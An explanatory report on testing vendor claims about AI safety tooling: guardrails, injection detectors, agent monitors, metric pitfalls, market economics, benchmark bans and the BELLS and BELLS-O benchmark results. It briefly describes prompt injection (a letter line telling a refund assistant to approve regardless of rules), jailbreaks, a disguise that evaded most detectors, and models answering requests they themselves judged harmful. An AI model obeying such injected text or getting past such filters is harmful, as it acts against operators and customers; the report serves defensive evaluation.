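# How buyers and regulators can test vendor claims about AI safety tooling

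## What is sold as AI safety tooling, and what do vendors claim for it?

AI safety tooling means the products and services that companies sell to prevent, detect or rule out harmful behaviour by AI systems. Most of it protects applications built on a large language model, a program that responds to instructions in ordinary language. Some of these applications only talk to users, like the chatbot on a shop's website. Others are agents, which can also act through tools the operator gives them, such as a database or a payment system. Operators buy safety tooling to stop both kinds from inventing facts, leaking private data or following the wrong person's instructions. The sellers are cloud providers, established security firms and start-ups.

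### Where each product sits

An airline might use an AI assistant to handle refunds. A customer writes that a flight left six hours late, attaches a letter and asks for a refund.

The message first passes through a guardrail, a filter outside the AI model that blocks inputs or outputs it classifies as unsafe. It checks inputs for abusive content, private data, and jailbreaks, which are a user's attempts to get the model to break its own rules. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells such filters as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (AWS, 2026) introduced a separate check for each type of attack, so a developer can run one without the others.

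Next the application fetches documents: the airline's refund rules and the customer's letter. These could contain prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content an AI system reads and meant to make it act against its user or operator. For example, a line in the letter might tell the assistant to approve the refund whatever the rules. Prompt-injection detectors are guardrails built to catch this. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields looks for injections in documents as well as attacks in the user's own message, according to Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026), a directory of such products. Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint* advises customers of its detector, Lakera Guard, to screen documents that rarely change once, when they enter the knowledge base, rather than at every request, which saves time and money but relies heavily on one check.

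The model now acts through tool calls, such as looking up the flight's departure time in the booking system and then sending money through the payment system. An agent monitor is a product that watches what an AI system does, including its tool calls, and raises alerts. Some monitors can also stop the system. *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how one of them works. Zenity's software maps the agents on a company's network and records which tools and data each can reach. It flags excess permissions, such as write access to a database that an agent only needs to read. Administrators write in plain English what agents must not do, and the software turns this into rules and checks every action against them. Depending on how serious the breach is, it blocks the action or shuts the agent down.

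A tool's output can also contain a prompt injection, so some developers check it with a guardrail. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, published sample code for this. If the guardrail service fails, the code withholds the tool's output when blocking is switched on but lets it through unchecked in detection-only mode. Two customers of the same product can therefore have quite different protection during an outage.

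An output filter checks the answer for harmful text, leaked data or false statements about the refund rules before the customer sees it. A log then records the whole exchange so that staff can later work out what went wrong.

Red-teaming services, alignment audits and certificates are not part of this path. Red teamers make authorised attempts to make a system fail, to find its weaknesses. One supplier, Dreadnode, runs simulated cyberattacks on agents and advertises more than 100 tactics (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). An alignment audit examines whether the model itself, apart from any filters the airline later adds, has goals or habits its developer did not intend. In certification, an outside body formally states that a product or organisation meets a written standard. A certificate may concern how the vendor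 runs its offices and have no bearing on the refund.

### Who owns the products

On 20 November 2026, Agent Security Index listed 17 guardrail products. Five are open source or have an open-source edition. Two of those five look abandoned, because LLM Guard's developers stopped maintaining it in July 2026 and nobody has changed Vigil's code since January 2024. Of the twelve commercial products, only Lasso Security and NeuralTrust are listed without a larger company as owner. The directory's editors check each entry against the vendor's site or another public source, and the "Lab" entry is "pending" for all 17 products.

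Large firms bought much of this market in about two years. Forrester counted eight purchases in 18 months, totalling more than $2 billion, in *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* (2025). Palo Alto Networks paid $650 million for Protect AI, Check Point about $300 million for Lakera, CrowdStrike $260 million for Pangea and F5 $180 million for CalypsoAI. In August 2026 Fortinet bought Virtue AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026). In November CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Dreadnode and Fiddler AI, which tests agents before launch and filters their traffic afterwards. In December F5 agreed to pay about $700 million for Zenity.

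Product names change, so an old test result may be for a product now sold under another name. For example, Lakera Guard has become Check Point's AI Guardrails (Check Point, 2026). One company may also offer the guardrail, the monitor and the red team that tests both, as CrowdStrike will once its acquisitions close.

### Performance claims

Vendors make four kinds of claims about these products. Performance claims quantify how well the product works ("blocks 97%"). Coverage claims list the threats it addresses ("protects against the OWASP Top 10"). Process claims state that the product or its maker met some standard ("certified"). Outcome claims promise the result the buyer wants ("makes your AI safe").

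Numerical claims are harder to check than they look. A buyer or regulator needs to know what the tester measured, on which data and in which configuration, who the tester was, and what the tool was compared with.

In June 2026 AWS extended its Automated Reasoning checks, a component of Bedrock Guardrails, to its Sydney data centres. The component compares a model's answer with a written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertised "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses from large language models". The launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), had given the same figure in August 2025. AWS did not name a data set, method or tester in either announcement. "Up to" also makes 99% a maximum, so the claim would still hold if the product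 reached 99% once and 60% every time after that.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), written mostly by AWS staff, tests the same product in detail. Neither the announcements nor the paper ties the advertised figure to this test, but the test shows how a 99% figure can arise. As the paper describes it, the product works in two stages. First, language models translate the policy into logical rules. Then, for each answer to be checked, three language models separately translate the answer into logic, and a solver (a program that tests whether one statement follows from others) compares the result with the rules. By default, the product approves an answer only if the three translations agree and the claim follows from the rules.

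The researchers took questions about policy documents from an existing data set. They used 377 correct answers and 186 that the product should reject. They made most of the 186 by deleting a condition from a correct answer or reversing its claim. They ran each of the 563 examples three times. In the table, "flagged" means any verdict other than approval.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
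| Wrong answers | 548 | 10 | 558 |
| Correct answers | 962 | 169 | 1,131 |
| All answers | 1,510 | 179 | 1,689 |

These counts give three measures. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that a product flags, here 548 of 558 wrong answers, or 98.2%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 962 of 1,131 correct answers, or 85%. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 558 of 1,689 answers, or 33%. That share reflects how many bad examples the researchers chose to include, and the airline's base rate may be very different.

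The headline figure in An and colleagues' paper is 99.4% "soundness", which they define as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions. The product wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions. A checker that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure, as would any checker if no answer were wrong. If one answer in a hundred were wrong, a checker that approved everything would still score 99%. The product's accuracy, meaning the share of its decisions that were right, was 42.4%. About one in 18 of the answers it approved was wrong.

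The researchers disclose most of this. They write that a tool can score higher on soundness by abstaining, and they report the other measures beside it. They also have a reasonable defence of the design, since a bank may much prefer a withheld answer to a false promise of a loan, and a withheld answer can go back to the model for revision or on to a human. When they let a model revise its rejected answers on a real company's policy, the share of approved answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. For such a customer the product may be a good buy. But hardly anyone who reads "99% accuracy" in an announcement will expect the tool to reject 85% of correct answers.

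The terms used to report results can also mislead. An and colleagues count an approval as the "positive" result, so their published false-positive rate of 1.8% is the share of wrong answers that were approved. A buyer who compared it with another vendor's false-positive rate would be comparing missed errors with false alarms.

The remaining questions change the picture again:

- **Data.** The researchers concede that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes real models make. Their version of the data set is not public, so outsiders cannot rerun the test.
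- **Configuration.** The main test used rules that no human had corrected. In a small trial on Ryanair's refund policy, several person-hours of correction raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none, in 62 decisions. Only about a third of those cases were held out from the correction work.
- **Alternative.** A single general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simply asked to judge the same answers, approved 400 correct ones against the product's 169. It also approved 35 wrong ones against the product's 10.

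AWS also promises "mathematical guarantees", but these cover only part of the process. Language models first translate the English into logic, and only the solver's step after that is a proof. In an example from AWS's own *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student's claim to an extension based on a fake doctor's note might count as valid if the rules have no variable for whether the note is genuine. According to the same documentation, the checks offer no protection against prompt injection, work only in English, and return findings without blocking anything, so the customer's own software has to act on them.

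Other vendors disclose less. In autumn 2026, CrowdStrike's page for Falcon Guardian, an agent monitor with guardrail functions, advertised a 99% "detection efficacy of prompt attacks". A footnote attributes the figure to "internal benchmark testing", which identifies who ran the test but doesn't answer the other four questions. The page gives no false-positive rate. Buyers can learn very little from a detection rate without one, since a filter that blocked every message would detect 100% of attacks.

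The evaluation guide for Lakera Guard has the opposite gap. It tells customers that a successful evaluation typically achieves a false-positive rate of "~0.1% on your production data", but gives no detection rate alongside it. A filter that blocked nothing would have a false-positive rate of zero, so this figure alone doesn't show how well the product works. The product has four sensitivity levels, from lenient to strict. The guide advises customers to start lenient, to avoid the strict default policy when testing, and to adjust the settings with Lakera's experts as results come in. This is sensible advice for running the product, but it means that the 0.1% applies to a tuned installation, and a buyer needs the detection rate at the same setting.

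Speed and price matter as well. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of such filters, argues that a 95% detection rate at a dollar and three seconds per call is no substitute for 90% at a tenth of a cent and a tenth of a second. Buyers can easily verify vendors' speed claims by timing the responses. Detection claims are harder to check, and published rankings do not always help. *BELLS-O* points out that one ranking of 24 systems comes from a guardrail vendor whose own products lead most of its categories. It also warns against scoring guardrails on attack collections built to test models. Attackers tuned many of those prompts against one particular model, so the score partly reflects that model.

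A performance claim therefore needs both rates, measured at one stated setting and product version. The test cases should be held out, meaning the vendor has not seen them and could not have tuned the product on them. The tester should have no stake in the result, and should run the same cases through the cheap alternative, a general-purpose model asked to do the same job.

### Coverage, process and outcome claims

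Vendors usually base coverage claims on a public list. The most popular lists come from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes rankings of software risks, including one for language-model applications and one for agents. Palo Alto Networks claims "mitigation coverage across all 10 OWASP Agentic AI risks". "Mitigation" could mean blocking an attack, logging it, or offering consulting advice about it. The claim also includes no success rate, so a filter that stopped one injection in fifty would arguably cover injection. Lakera was more careful when it mapped its products to the 2025 list for language models, writing that its runtime filter cannot handle supply-chain weaknesses such as a tampered component. Akamai, which sells a competing filter, has noted the release of a 2026 edition, so "the OWASP Top 10" is ambiguous without a year.

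Some vendors count techniques instead. CrowdStrike says Falcon Guardian detects prompt injection "spanning 200+ techniques", and it maintains its own taxonomy of them. A higher count may only mean that the vendor has divided the same attacks into finer categories. Buyers and regulators can ask for a table with one row per listed risk, showing what the product does about that risk and how often it succeeded in a test.

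A process claim can be true without showing how well a product works. Lakera Guard, for example, is listed in a public registry of cloud services (the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Lakera Guard*). The scheme documents a service's security controls through a questionnaire with yes, no and not-applicable answers. A vendor could truthfully answer yes to every question about controls and still sell a detector that misses most attacks. To weigh a process claim, a buyer needs the text of the standard, the part of the business it covers, the date, and the name of whoever checked the answers. Today's AI certificates vary a good deal in what they attest.

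Vendors tend to offer the least evidence for claims about outcomes, which need the most. For example, CrowdStrike's product page uses the line "Secure the entire AI estate". Supporting such a promise directly would require comparing similar deployments with and without the product and counting the harmful incidents in each. Serious incidents may be rare, so the comparison would have to cover many deployments or a long period, and a year without incidents proves little if nobody attacked. The incidents also have to be counted independently of the product, because its log omits any it failed to detect.

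Sometimes a buyer can turn an outcome claim into something testable. When F5 announced the Zenity purchase in December 2026, its chief executive, François Locoh-Donou, said, "Together, we can stop the wrong actions without slowing the right ones," Deutscher reported. A buyer could test this by measuring the detection rate for harmful actions, and the false-positive rate and delay for harmless ones. Locoh-Donou gave no figures for these, and could hardly have done so for the combined product, since F5 has yet to integrate the technology and expects to close the deal by April 2027.

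## Why is it hard for buyers to tell good products from bad?

Few buyers know a guardrail's detection rate and false-positive rate when they buy it, and many still don't know them a year later. Economists have two accounts of how this affects a market. In one, only sellers know how good their products are. In the other, sellers don't know either. The difference matters to regulators because they can't make a vendor disclose a rate that nobody has measured.

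### Lemons

The economist Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described a market in which only the sellers know the quality. The example was used cars, where a "lemon" is American slang for a bad one, but the argument works equally well for guardrails. Suppose four vendors sell products of different quality:

| Vendor | Yearly value to a buyer | Yearly cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
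| A | $100,000 | $85,000 |
| B | $80,000 | $68,000 |
| C | $60,000 | $51,000 |
| D | $40,000 | $34,000 |

Buyers know this range but can't tell which product is which, so they will pay only the average value, $70,000. Vendor A can't cover its costs at that price and leaves. The remaining three products are worth $60,000 on average, which is too little for B, so B leaves. Buyers will then pay only $50,000, and C leaves too. Only D, the worst product, is left, and it sells for $40,000. Buyers would have paid more than A's costs if they could have recognised A's product.

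In Akerlof's model, the market disappears even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner. The quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of *p*/2. Buyers value that car at three quarters of *p*, so nobody buys.

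An extra copy of software, unlike an extra car, costs the maker little, so a good vendor facing low prices may cut its research rather than leave the market. Buyers then end up with worse products, just as they would if the vendor left.

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) uses Akerlof's argument to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. Anderson adds that the person who chooses a product is often not the one who suffers when it fails. Managers knowingly buy second-rate products from big-name suppliers because doing so makes them less likely to lose their jobs when something goes wrong.

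Product reviews could help, but reviewers tend to measure what is easy to measure. The security writer Schneier (2007) complained in *A Security Market for Lemons* that firewall reviews compared packets per second and intrusion detector reviews compared the number of attack signatures. CrowdStrike's "200+ techniques" is a similar kind of figure.

### Silver bullets

In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Grigg (2008) accepts that buyers of security are ignorant but argues that sellers are not necessarily better informed. Grigg calls a product a silver bullet if people sell it as effective without any rational means of backing up the claim. In Grigg's example, the owner and the manufacturer of a burglar alarm can both check that it switches on and beeps, but neither can check that it reduces burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it would not settle the question, because that burglar may be incompetent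 or unlike the next one.

Companies still have to buy something, and Grigg argues that they buy what their competitors buy. After a breach, customers and journalists ask why the victim lacked a product that everyone else had. The bad publicity can cost more than the breach, so companies settle on the same set of products, which they call best practice. They have little reason to drop one of these products even when many experts criticise it.

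In Financial Cryptography's *Proving that you know something about security* (2008), Grigg printed an anonymous reader's objection that vendors spend all their time on security and must know more than their customers. The objection is partly right for AI safety tooling, because a vendor can run its guardrail on a fixed set of attacks and harmless messages and count the errors. AWS staff did roughly this for Automated Reasoning checks, and the 85% false-positive rate appeared in their research paper but not in the announcements. Here the seller knew something important that most buyers did not, as in Akerlof's market.

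Vendors also have data from many customers, which gives them a broader view than any single customer has. For example, the *Master Services Agreement* of Mindgard, which sells AI red teaming, lets the company use aggregated performance data from its service for benchmarking.

Neither buyers nor vendors know how a guardrail will perform against attackers who have not yet tried to beat it. Testers can write thousands of prompt injections and hire red teams to attack the guardrail, so it is much easier to test than the burglar alarm in Grigg's example. But these attacks may differ from next year's. A vendor's own logs don't solve this problem, because they leave out the attacks the guardrail missed.

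According to Grigg, refuting the silver-bullet account for a given product requires finding information that one side holds and showing that the market would work if the other side had it too. Claims about performance on fixed tests largely meet this condition, so disclosing both error rates would help a good deal. Outcome claims such as "makes your AI safe" don't meet it, because the vendor has no undisclosed evidence that would settle them. Somebody has to produce that evidence by testing the product or counting incidents.

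Lemons theory predicts that prices fall when buyers can't recognise quality, yet large firms have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for guardrail companies. These firms may have inspected the products closely. They may also expect each customer to buy whatever its competitors buy, and on Grigg's account that would make the acquisitions sound investments even if the products were poor. The high prices therefore don't show that buyers can tell good products from bad.

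### Why experience teaches buyers little

People who buy a bad car usually find out, but the airline in the earlier example may never learn whether its guardrail works. If a year passes without a known incident, perhaps nobody attacked the assistant, or the guardrail stopped the attacks, or some attacks succeeded and nobody noticed. A log full of blocked messages is not much better evidence. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a filter would block 10,000 of every million harmless messages, and all of these could look like stopped attacks in a vendor's monthly report.

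Even a buyer who notices every successful attack learns slowly when attacks are rare. Suppose the airline faces a 10% chance of one serious attack each year, and a good guardrail would stop 90% of such attacks while a poor one would stop 50%. The chance of a year without harm is then 99% with the good guardrail and 95% with the poor one. If the airline initially thought it was equally likely to have either, it would be 51% confident that it had the good one after one year without harm, and 60% confident after ten. The vendor would have replaced the product several times by then.

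If attacks were frequent, the airline would soon know which product it had. With 100 serious attacks a year, the good product would let through about 10 and the poor one about 50. Grigg contrasts Barings, a British bank that looked secure until a single breach destroyed it, with Visa, which is comparatively solid and suffers enough frauds, millions a year, to learn from its losses.

Buyers of guardrails learn about false alarms and delays much faster than they learn about missed attacks. Customers complain when a guardrail blocks a legitimate refund request, and staff notice when it is slow, but a missed attack may leave no trace. This gives vendors a reason to tune their products to raise fewer false alarms, even if they then miss more attacks.

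Survey evidence from ordinary computer security suggests that the problem is old. In Forrester research commissioned by Microsoft and the security firm RSA, nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely between them. Grigg, who quotes the research in Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), concedes that this doesn't show whether the sellers knew any better.

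### Contracts that forbid publishing test results

If each buyer learns little alone, buyers could pool their results. Some vendors' contracts forbid this.

Vendors' bans on publishing benchmarks began with databases. In 1982 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published speed tests of several database products, in which Oracle's was very slow. DeWitt said in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, telephoned the head of his department and demanded his dismissal. The university refused. Oracle then banned its customers from publishing benchmarks, and other vendors copied the ban, now known as the DeWitt clause. According to *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (Databricks, 2021), the clause is a main reason why published comparisons so often leave the products anonymous.

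Security vendors used such clauses too. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software and the Gauntlet firewall, printed on many of its disks that "the customer will not publish reviews of this product without prior consent". In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewalls, including Gauntlet, although the company had refused permission. Gauntlet did badly, and Network Associates protested, citing its clause. New York's attorney general investigated, sued, and won in January 2003 (*The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc.*, text of the ruling on FindLaw).

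The state won on narrow grounds. On its disks, the company presented the ban as one of several "rules and regulations", but the licence in the box, which it described as the entire agreement, contained no such ban. The court held that the wording on the disks could deceive customers into thinking some outside law forbade reviews. It prohibited that wording and ordered the company to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before restricting reviews again. The judge did not decide whether a vendor may put an openly worded ban in the licence. Observers quoted in CRN's *Judge: Drop Speech Ban* expected the case to have little effect on the industry.

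Vendors can defend requiring consent on the grounds that a reviewer who has to ask first is more likely to test the current version, as FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) explains. Outdated tests are a fair concern for products that change monthly, but requiring reviewers to state the version they tested would address it without giving the vendor a veto.

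Terms vary among current sellers of AI safety tooling. Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025), which covers all the company's products, forbids customers to "disclose, publish or otherwise make publicly available any benchmark, performance or comparison tests". The ban includes tests by a contractor the customer hires, and the agreement binds even those who only evaluate a product. It caps most liability at $1 million or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater, but the cap doesn't apply to breaches of the section containing this ban. The agreement was apparently still in force in February 2026, when the company's *Legal Document Archive* listed no superseded version later than June 2022. Customers may still test the products privately, but other buyers don't benefit from those tests.

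By contrast, AWS's *Service Terms* (2026), which cover Bedrock Guardrails, let customers "perform benchmarks or comparative tests or evaluations". In return, AWS may test the customer's own products and publish the results, whatever the customer's terms say. This condition doesn't burden a bank or a university, but it stops a rival from publishing tests of AWS while forbidding tests of its own products.

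The AWS terms require anyone who runs a benchmark to give AWS "all information necessary to replicate such Benchmark". Read literally, that includes the test cases, even if the tester publishes nothing. Sharing the cases allows AWS to replicate the results, but the cases are then no longer held out for testing the next version. AWS also treats customers' test observations about beta services as confidential.

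Guardrails AI's *Terms of Use* (2025) do not explicitly ban benchmarking in their list of restrictions, but they forbid customers to "disclose or transmit any data contained in the Platform" to outsiders. A cautious lawyer might think this covers detailed results. Free pilots are "solely for internal evaluation purposes", so publishing results from one is even riskier. A buyer who wants to share results should clarify with the vendor whether this is allowed before signing.

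Competition can undo these bans. In 2021 Databricks published a database benchmark in which it did better than its rival Snowflake. It also replaced its own ban with a reciprocal clause like the one AWS uses, according to the database blog Small Datum (2021). Cube's *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database* reports that Snowflake then loosened its terms too. A guardrail vendor that expects to win a fair comparison has the same reason to allow one.

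### What can inform a buyer

Akerlof explained that used cars still sell because markets develop institutions that make up for buyers' ignorance. Several such institutions exist for AI safety tooling, and each works under particular conditions.

**Reputation** works when customers discover quality through use and can punish a bad seller by going elsewhere. It should be fairly reliable for speed, support and false alarms. It is a weak guide to detection, because satisfied customers may not have noticed the attacks that got through. There may also be few customers to ask. G2, a site that collects buyers' opinions of software, had a single review on its *Lakera Guard Reviews* page in March 2026. Acquisitions add to the problem by putting old products under new names.

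Guarantees move risk to the seller if they cover the failure the buyer fears. Palo Alto Networks warrants that its subscription products will perform materially as its published specifications describe, and promises a correction or a partial refund if they don't. It expressly does not warrant protection against all threats. Unless the specifications include a detection rate, a missed attack probably doesn't breach the warranty.

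A free trial can remove much of the seller's advantage if the buyer tests the product with labelled attacks and harmless messages from its own application. A trial on ordinary traffic mostly reveals false alarms and delay, because that traffic may contain few attacks or none. When customers can't publish their results, every buyer also has to repeat the same work.

**Open-source rivals** give buyers a free baseline, and anyone may test them and publish the results. Buyers have little reason to pay for a product that can't beat this baseline on the same cases. Software that lets developers swap one guardrail for another makes the comparison easier. Mozilla.ai offers such an interface, although in August 2026 its page on *Lakera Guard* had no benchmark results yet. Buyers can't compare a commercial product with the baseline until someone runs both, and the baseline loses value once its developers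 stop maintaining it, as seems to have happened with LLM Guard and Vigil.

Insurers have the strongest motive to find out which products work, because they pay when one fails. They also see insurance claims from many companies, so they can learn from events too rare for one customer to study. Anderson notes that insurers' laboratories already test equipment for their member companies. Grigg doubts that this carries over to security, because faulty wiring causes fires in much the same way every year, while attackers shift to whatever the standard test leaves out.

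Insurance also works poorly when many customers suffer losses at the same time, a problem that Anderson and Moore raise for computer attacks in general. An attack that defeats a popular guardrail may work against every customer using that guardrail, and the insurer would then face all their claims at once. Insurers are therefore likely to tell buyers most about frequent, separate losses, such as an assistant wrongly granting refunds, and least about rare attacks that work against every customer.

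## How well do guardrails perform when someone other than the vendor measures them?

Buyers who learn little from their own experience can look at other people's tests, but most of these come from guardrail vendors. According to *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), the first public, independent test was GuardBench (2024), which pools 40 existing sets of safety prompts. It mainly covers guardrail models from IBM and Meta, and Waibl and colleagues point out that it doesn't report cost or speed. Two later benchmarks, BELLS and its successor BELLS-O, cover more products.

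### BELLS: a simple question beats five products

In January and February 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues tested five guardrails for BELLS: Lakera Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, Meta's Prompt Guard, LLM Guard and LangKit. All except Lakera Guard are open source, though people often describe all five as commercial products. The researchers also tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving each a few lines of instructions to answer 1 if a request was harmful and 0 if it was benign.

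The scored cases were 330 harmless requests, 330 plainly harmful ones and 4,165 jailbreaks built from harmful requests. The BELLS score combines three rates:

score = ¼ × (detection rate on jailbreaks) + ¼ × (detection rate on plain harmful requests) + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

Under this formula, a filter that blocks everything scores 0.5, as does one that blocks nothing, so useful scores lie between 0.5 and 1. The table shows the best and worst general-purpose models and all five guardrails.

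| System | Jailbreaks detected | Plain harmful requests detected | Harmless requests flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Mistral Large | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

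All six general-purpose models ranked above all five guardrails. Mariaccia and colleagues call this the "bitter lesson" of misuse detection, meaning that general ability matters more than specialised design. They also found that models often answered requests that the same models, when asked separately, classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for up to 30% of requests and Mistral Large for more than half. Also asking the model whether the request was harmful would have caught many of these.

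The ranking is not clear-cut. The gap between Mistral Large and NeMo is much smaller than the margin of error on either score. NeMo, the best product, also works by sending the request to a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard look for attack patterns, but half of the detection score came from plain questions without any. The researchers reply that real filters have to handle both. That is a good reason not to rely on LLM Guard alone, but it doesn't show that LLM Guard is bad at detecting attack patterns. GPT-4 did the first round of labelling for the test set. People reviewed the borderline and harmful labels, but the researchers concede that GPT-4 may have kept a slight advantage.

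### BELLS-O: 33 systems on the same cases

BELLS-O, first published in June 2026 and revised since, is the broadest independent comparison so far. Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the researchers is a guardrail vendor, and the UK AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. Mariaccia worked on both benchmarks, so the second is partly a correction of the first by one of its own researchers.

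The researchers separated three jobs: detecting jailbreaks, detecting prompt injections, and content moderation, which means judging whether a request or an answer is harmful when nobody has tried to disguise it.

To test moderation of requests, the researchers collected 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories, such as self-harm and cybercrime, and 300 harmless prompts. In most categories, they wrote 30 of the harmful prompts by hand, took 40 from public collections and generated 30 with a language model. Two of the researchers approved every prompt. To test moderation of answers, they used 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless request-answer pairs. An AI model wrote all the answers, and the researchers checked 200 of the harmful pairs and all the harmless ones.

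AI-generated test cases can favour one of the systems being tested. In the first run, a small Mistral model had the highest detection rate by a wide margin, at about 97%. The researchers became suspicious because a modified Mistral model had written the generated prompts. When they had an unrelated model reword those prompts, the Mistral model's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. A vendor that generates test cases with a model related to its own product could unintentionally inflate its score in the same way.

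Each system's accuracy barely changed across five runs of the moderation tests (the standard deviation was at most 0.74 percentage points). The limited number of prompts causes more uncertainty, so each published rate has a 95% interval, a range of true rates consistent with the result. Qwen3Guard, a guardrail model from Alibaba, detected 94.9% of harmful prompts, with an interval of 93.4% to 96.1%. It raised no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts, which is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 1.3%.

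These are some of the results for moderating requests:

| System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | guardrail | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | general | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| Ministral 3B | general | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 |
| Lakera Guard | guardrail | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | general | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 |
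| OpenAI's moderation service | guardrail | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general | 74.0% | 0.0% | not timed |
| Llama Guard 4 | guardrail | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | guardrail | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

The differences between Qwen3Guard and the next two systems in the table are small enough to be due to chance. When checking answers, three general models and two guardrails tied for the lead, with detection rates between 94.3% and 96.1%. Specialised guardrails and general models both range from excellent to poor at moderating content, so a system's type does little to predict how well it performs. Google's ShieldGemma has no false positives but misses four out of five harmful requests.

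Settings affect results about as much as the choice of system does. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", and its detection rate drops from 94.9% to 82.3% if the user treats that label as safe. The general models all received the same short instruction. A longer one raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 10 points but lowered GPT-5.2's.

The results were different for jailbreaks and prompt injections. The jailbreak tests used about 19,000 prompts from four collections, and the injection tests used about 2,200 from two. These tests were run only once.

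| System | Type | Jailbreaks detected | Harmless requests in jailbreak form flagged | Injections detected | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | guardrail | 95.3% | 81.9% | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard | guardrail | 72.7% | 58.5% | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | general | 88.2% | 14.7% | 69.2% | 2.6% |

Lakera Guard detected the most jailbreaks, but it also flagged four in five harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak. All five specialised detectors flagged more than 25% of these harmless requests. GPT-5.2, a general model, detected 90.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the specialised detectors respond to the form of an attack, while general models respond more to what the person is asking for.

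A buyer may disagree with the researchers' labels. Few honest airline customers would phrase a baggage question as a jailbreak, and the airline may be happy to block those who do. For such a buyer, 81.9% greatly overstates the harm from false alarms.

One form of disguise got most attacks past nearly every system, with a median detection rate of 11.6%. The two detectors that caught most of the disguised text also flagged it when the request was harmless.

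PIGuard and Lakera Guard clearly beat the general models at detecting injections, but there are reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers asked the general models whether a text was harmful, not whether it contained an injection, so a model that correctly judged an injection to be mild got no credit. Nearly all of the lead comes from one of the two collections, where PIGuard detected 85.2% of injections and GPT-5.2 only 36.5%. On the other collection, they detected 99.0% and 96.0%. Both collections have been public for two years or more, so the makers of a detector could have trained it on them.

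The typical guardrail was about five times as fast as the typical general model on content moderation and 37 times as fast on jailbreaks. Part of the gap is because the researchers ran many guardrails on their own rented processor but reached most general models over the internet. Among systems reached over the internet, guardrails were still about three times as fast at moderation.

Cost depends mostly on how the buyer runs the system. Qwen3Guard cost 13 cents per 1,000 requests when it handled them one at a time and less than half a cent in large batches. The general model gpt-oss-120b cost 6 cents for the same requests. In the jailbreak and injection tests, GPT-5.2 cost about a dollar per 1,000 requests. A small company that rents a processor for its own guardrail also pays for the hours the processor sits idle.

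BELLS-O includes no long conversations, agents or real customer traffic, and its prompts are almost all in English. Every moderation case is clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so the false-positive rates don't cover borderline requests. The 33 systems tested do not include guardrails from AWS or CrowdStrike, and the researchers could not get access to two other commercial systems. Most of the independent evidence is therefore about free models, and many of the products companies pay for remain untested.

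### Why the ranking changed between 2025 and 2026

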